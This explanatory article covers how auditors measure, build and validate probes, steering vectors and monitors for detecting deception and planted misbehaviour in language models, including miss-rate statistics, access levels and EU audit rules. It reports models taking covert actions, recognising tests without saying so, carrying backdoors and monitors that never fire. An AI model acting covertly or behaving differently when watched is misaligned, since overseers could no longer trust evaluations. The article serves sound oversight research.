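The auditor first runs about a thousand ordinary, unlabeled texts through the model and stores the activation vectors for each layer and token position. The vectors' lengths show where the spikes are, and therefore which tokens would dominate an average. Comparing the average vector with the spread around it gives gamma, which predicts how many SAE features will be dead. The number of principal components that hold 90% of the variance shows whether a few directions account for most of it.

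An auditor can use these numbers to catch a bad set-up early, but not to confirm that a tool will work, because a model with tidy activations may still compute its answers in a way the tool doesn't measure. The numbers also contain no information about whether the model deceives anyone.

Based on these measurements, the auditor first leaves spiked tokens out of the stored activations, because they distort the average. The auditor then subtracts the average, whitens the vectors if a few components dominate, and sets steering strength relative to the spread of activations across ordinary texts. Each correction removes a known numerical defect, but only a test can show whether that defect caused the tool to fail.

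Next, the auditor rebuilds the tool from the new model's own activations. A deception probe needs labelled texts, preferably with several wordings of the instructions, because these probes are very sensitive to wording. If labels are scarce, anchored probes or a linear map can transfer a probe from an open model. A high AUROC on fresh examples shows that the probe can separate the kinds of text the auditor wrote, but it may do so by topic or style, and it may fail when the model deceives without being instructed to.

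To test whether a tool works on an unfamiliar model, the auditor fine-tunes copies of the model to misbehave in known ways, fixes the alarm threshold in advance, and counts how many planted cases the tool catches. Some copies should receive harmless training instead, because otherwise a tool that merely detects fine-tuning would catch every planted case. Planting each behaviour in more than one way also helps, since the method affects how easy the behaviour is to find. A pass shows that the tool can find this kind of behaviour in this model, but it is much weaker evidence about behaviours that arise naturally, whose concepts may not stand out.

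### Thirty planted cases without a miss

Suppose the tool catches all 30 planted cases. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of catching 30 independent cases in a row is (1 − m)^30. Setting this to 5% gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

A tool that misses 9.5% of cases would therefore still get a perfect score one time in twenty. With 95% confidence, the auditor can say only that the miss rate is below about 10%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases tested gives nearly the same limit.

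| Planted cases | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 19% |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 15% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.1% |

The calculation depends on what counts as a case. An auditor who runs 30 prompts on one model trained to flatter its users has 30 cases of flattery in that model, but only one case of a hidden behaviour. To make a claim about hidden behaviours in general, the auditor has to count behaviours rather than prompts, and even AuditBench has only 14 behaviours.

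The limit also applies only to behaviours like the planted ones. Those are not a random sample of what ordinary training produces, and planting more of them would not make the sample random.

False alarms need to be measured the same way, because a tool that flags everything would also have no misses. If a tool raises no false alarms in 30 harmless conversations, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 10%, or nearly 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

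### When a monitor stays silent

How much a silent monitor should reassure us depends on its miss rate m and its false-alarm rate f:

odds of misbehaviour after silence = odds before × m / (1 − f)

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent misbehaved during a task. If the monitor misses 10% of such cases and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, its silence lowers that probability to about 2.5%. If the monitor never raises an alarm on any task, the probability stays at 20%. An auditor who hasn't measured the monitor's miss rate can't tell these two situations apart, and so can't treat silence as evidence of safety.

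It is easy to accidentally build a monitor that never raises an alarm. Gemma-3-12B's activation vectors are about 4,000 times as long as Llama-3.1-8B's, so a threshold chosen for raw scores on Gemma may be higher than any text can score on Llama. When Fomin and colleagues tested a direction on Qwen, its scores never reached the threshold. Running a monitor on more conversations doesn't solve the problem, because a monitor that misses one case due to a blind spot will miss similar cases for the same reason.

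### Forecasting whether a tool will work

Planting behaviours is laborious, so a cheap forecast would be useful. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes one for steering vectors, based on the logit lens. It uses prompts with a single-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and gives each layer a score:

A = share of prompts for which the lens's top token is the correct answer

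Measuring A requires known answers but no training. If A stays below 0.05 at every layer, Billa expects steering with a difference of averages to have almost no effect. If A exceeds 0.1 at some layer, steering will probably work, and it usually works best at the layer where A peaks.

On 24 matched concepts in five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest A and its strongest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Scores from a small Qwen model predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B almost as well (0.85), so an auditor could screen concepts on a smaller model first. According to Billa, the correlation arises because a steering vector works by raising the target token's output score, and the lens measures how well the concept already lines up with those scores.

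The forecast applies to steering, not detection. On Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect, so a low A is not a reason to rule out a probe.

The correlation is also inflated by concepts with an A near zero, for which steering almost never works. Among concepts with an A above 0.1, it fell to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, although it stayed at 0.84 or higher on Llama and two Qwen models. Across five concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, it was only 0.18, which is not statistically significant. The behaviors an auditor looks for, such as flattery, sabotage and deception, resemble that mixed set more than the matched one, and they have no single-token answer. The rule for choosing a layer can also fail. For geography in Gemma-2-2B, steering at the recommended layer had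 0.1% of the effect of steering at the best layer.

A low score may not rule out every kind of steering. Nadaf's function vectors sometimes worked where the lens did not reveal the answer, so Billa's lower threshold may apply only to vectors computed as differences of averages.

Another check asks whether the model relies on the direction that a probe reads. An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 removed that direction from the residual stream:

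h → h − (w · h) w

where w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If the behaviour continues at the same rate, the model probably wasn't using that direction. The author tested refusal and sycophancy in four model families and found that directions could detect a behaviour well, and even steer it, without passing this check.

The author also proposes a way to choose the direction before trying to remove it. The auditor computes the difference of averages, removes the direction along which examples within a class vary most, and computes the difference again. If the two results have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, the plain difference should work. Otherwise, the corrected one is better. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity was 0.54. Removing the plain direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while removing the corrected one lowered it by 17.

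This procedure gave the right answer in all 22 test cases, finding the 17 usable directions and raising a warning for the other five. But the author chose the 0.80 threshold from a gap in the same results, so the perfect score doesn't test it. Later layers may also rebuild a signal after it is removed, and the behaviour would then continue even though the model had used the direction. A probe that fails the check can still be a good detector, as long as whatever it reads keeps accompanying the behaviour. Failing is a reason to test the probe on different kinds of text before trusting it.

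### What each step requires from a closed model

An auditor can download an open model's weights and carry out all of these steps, but the developer of a closed model decides which ones the auditor can carry out.

| Step | Least access that is enough | Substitute with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measure lengths, averages and spread | Reading activations at every layer and token position | None |
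| Correct and rebuild a probe | The same activations, plus labelled texts | A probe on an open model that reads the transcripts |
| Forecast steering with the logit lens | Activations and the output matrix, which is part of the weights | None |
| Steer, or remove a direction | Changing activations while the model runs | Instructions in the prompt |
| Plant a behaviour | Fine-tuning rights, plus activations from the trained copy | A prompt that orders the behaviour |
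| Report a miss rate | The tool's results on the planted cases | Possible for black-box tools |

The text-only substitutes are much weaker. When a model is instructed to misbehave, the instruction is in its context, so a detector may respond to the instruction rather than to the misbehavior. *AgentDecept* used an open model to read Gemini's transcripts, but this measures how the open model represents the text and misses anything Gemini computed but did not write down.

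*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. AL1 covers text, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. AL2 adds token probabilities, some internal activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients, and lets the evaluator change activations. AL2 could be enough to build and test a probe if the developer exposes the right layers, but steering requires AL3.

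### The case against text-only audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that exchanging text with a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Testing can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, for example, is likely to go unnoticed. A text interface also hides which component produced an answer. A refusal might come from the model or from a separate filter, and the two may fail under different conditions. Finally, a developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

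With deeper access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures. They can also fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether an ability that safety training suppressed comes back. These methods don't require interpreting activations, so the poor results of probes and SAEs don't weaken this part of the argument.

The case for interpretability tools is less secure. Casper and colleagues consider whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could distinguish conservative from liberal users by the model's activations, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't. But an auditor can show only that certain classifiers failed, and a classifier can fail because of a spike or a badly chosen constant. This result needs a planted test, just as a silent monitor does. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools also outperformed every white-box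 tool.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes the other side of the debate, treating black-box access as the minimum that an informative audit needs. Black-box audits carry less risk for the developer and work regardless of what is inside the system. This helps with an unfamiliar architecture because auditors don't have to rebuild their list of questions to suit a new residual stream. The paper also argues that black-box results faithfully reflect how a system would behave in practice, but that is now harder to defend because models can often recognize a test.

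Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed passages about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of recognizing a test without mentioning it in 6.5% of cases, and mentioned it openly in 0.8%. An evaluator with ordinary text access could have done neither study, because the first required permission to edit the model's reasoning and the second required access to its activations. Apollo Research performs such evaluations and stands to gain from wider access. The 6.5% figure, unlike the o3 result, also depends on the reliability of the tools used to interpret activations.

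### Why developers refuse, and what they could offer

Developers' main fear about third-party access is theft. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a project supported by Google, drew on three workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies. It lists risks including stolen weights, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, tampering, accidental leaks, and accounts that remain open after an evaluation ends.

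Some of these risks arise with much less than full access. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal a model's width, and that an evaluator who works for several companies may carry trade secrets between them. Companies also have reason to refuse access because supervising outsiders takes staff time and a long evaluation can delay a release.

Casper and colleagues reply that financial auditors and nuclear inspectors handle comparable secrets under contracts and legal duties. They add that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

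One compromise is an interface through which auditors run their own code on the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This would allow every step in the table, but the interface needs careful design. Casper and colleagues warn that releasing products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the weights. A table of average vector lengths by layer and token position contains far less information, so even a cautious developer could probably release it.

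Another proposal has auditors develop their tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real one. For white-box tools, this recreates the transfer problem, because the mock will have its own spikes and coordinates. A probe trained on the mock would be of little use on the real model, so the auditor would have to submit code that measures the real model and rebuilds the tool there.

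If the developer runs the code, the auditor also has to trust the results the developer reports. The auditor could include test texts whose correct labels only the auditor knows, which would make it harder for the developer to report that a tool works when it doesn't.

A secure room at the developer's offices avoids most of these difficulties, since the auditor can work directly with the model but can't take it away. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. The drawbacks are travel, supervision and time.

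### Rules and agreements in late 2026

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission says its safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or the developer can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must receive adequate access, which can include activations, gradients and the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards.

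But the code calls for such access only where it is appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define "appropriate". They suggest that the code's phrases "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, a developer could follow best practice without showing evaluators any activations. The code is more specific about time and specifies at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, which is hardly enough time to plant behaviours and rebuild a tool.

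Regulators have stronger powers than private auditors. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that a company can be fined merely for refusing a request for information.

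The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such requests give the office far less access than recording activations would. The office may also lack the staff to do much of that recording itself. Days before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would closely resemble the secure-room model.

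Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its American counterpart has voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, Apollo Research still described outside evaluators' access as voluntary. It proposed giving them whatever access a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. This standard is sensible for white-box tools because an outsider could then check a developer's claim about a probe by repeating the measurement.

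### What an audit report should disclose

Readers of an audit can easily mistake technical detail for proof. Yoo (2026) tested this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, using the language model Qwen 2.5 7B as the auditor. It wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy, with different kinds of evidence attached. Some reports came with SAE features, logit-lens readings and similar internal evidence from Gemma 2 2B as it processed the passage. In a control condition, Yoo attached the internal evidence from a different passage without telling the auditor. Human reviewers then scored the reports from 1 to 5.

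| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts and notes from the passage | 4.68 | 1.00 | 3.87 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 2.50 | 10.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 5.00 | 9.65 |

The auditor cited the wrong evidence almost as often as the right evidence. In 39 of the 60 control reports, it reached largely correct conclusions but badly misused the internal evidence. Only three of those included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions were reasonable would have missed the misuse.

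Yoo's task was to interpret policy texts, which the auditor could do without any internal evidence, and both models were small. The experiment doesn't show how human experts would use such evidence when auditing a model. An audit team could still easily adopt its control by showing its analyst the tool's output for the wrong model in a few cases and checking whether the conclusions change. If they don't, the internal evidence isn't contributing anything.

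Yoo's results suggest that an audit report should list all the evidence the auditor received, the items the report relies on, and the known weaknesses of each. Casper and colleagues would add the level of access and the methods, because a clean result from text alone is weaker evidence than one from a fine-tuned copy. For a white-box monitor, a useful statement might read: "The probe read layer 20 of this version of the model, excluding the first token. At a threshold fixed in advance, it caught all 30 planted cases of false reporting, so the miss rate for such cases is below 10% with 95% confidence. It raised 2 false alarms on 300 harmless tasks. We did not test it on sabotage."

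Martino Lena argues that developers should also disclose the judgements behind their safety claims, such as when they decided to stop testing. Auditors should disclose theirs too, because the stopping rule affects the estimated miss rate. If an auditor adjusts the probe after every miss and reports only the final run of 30 successes, the 10% limit on the miss rate no longer holds. The auditor would need to freeze the probe and test it on 30 new cases.
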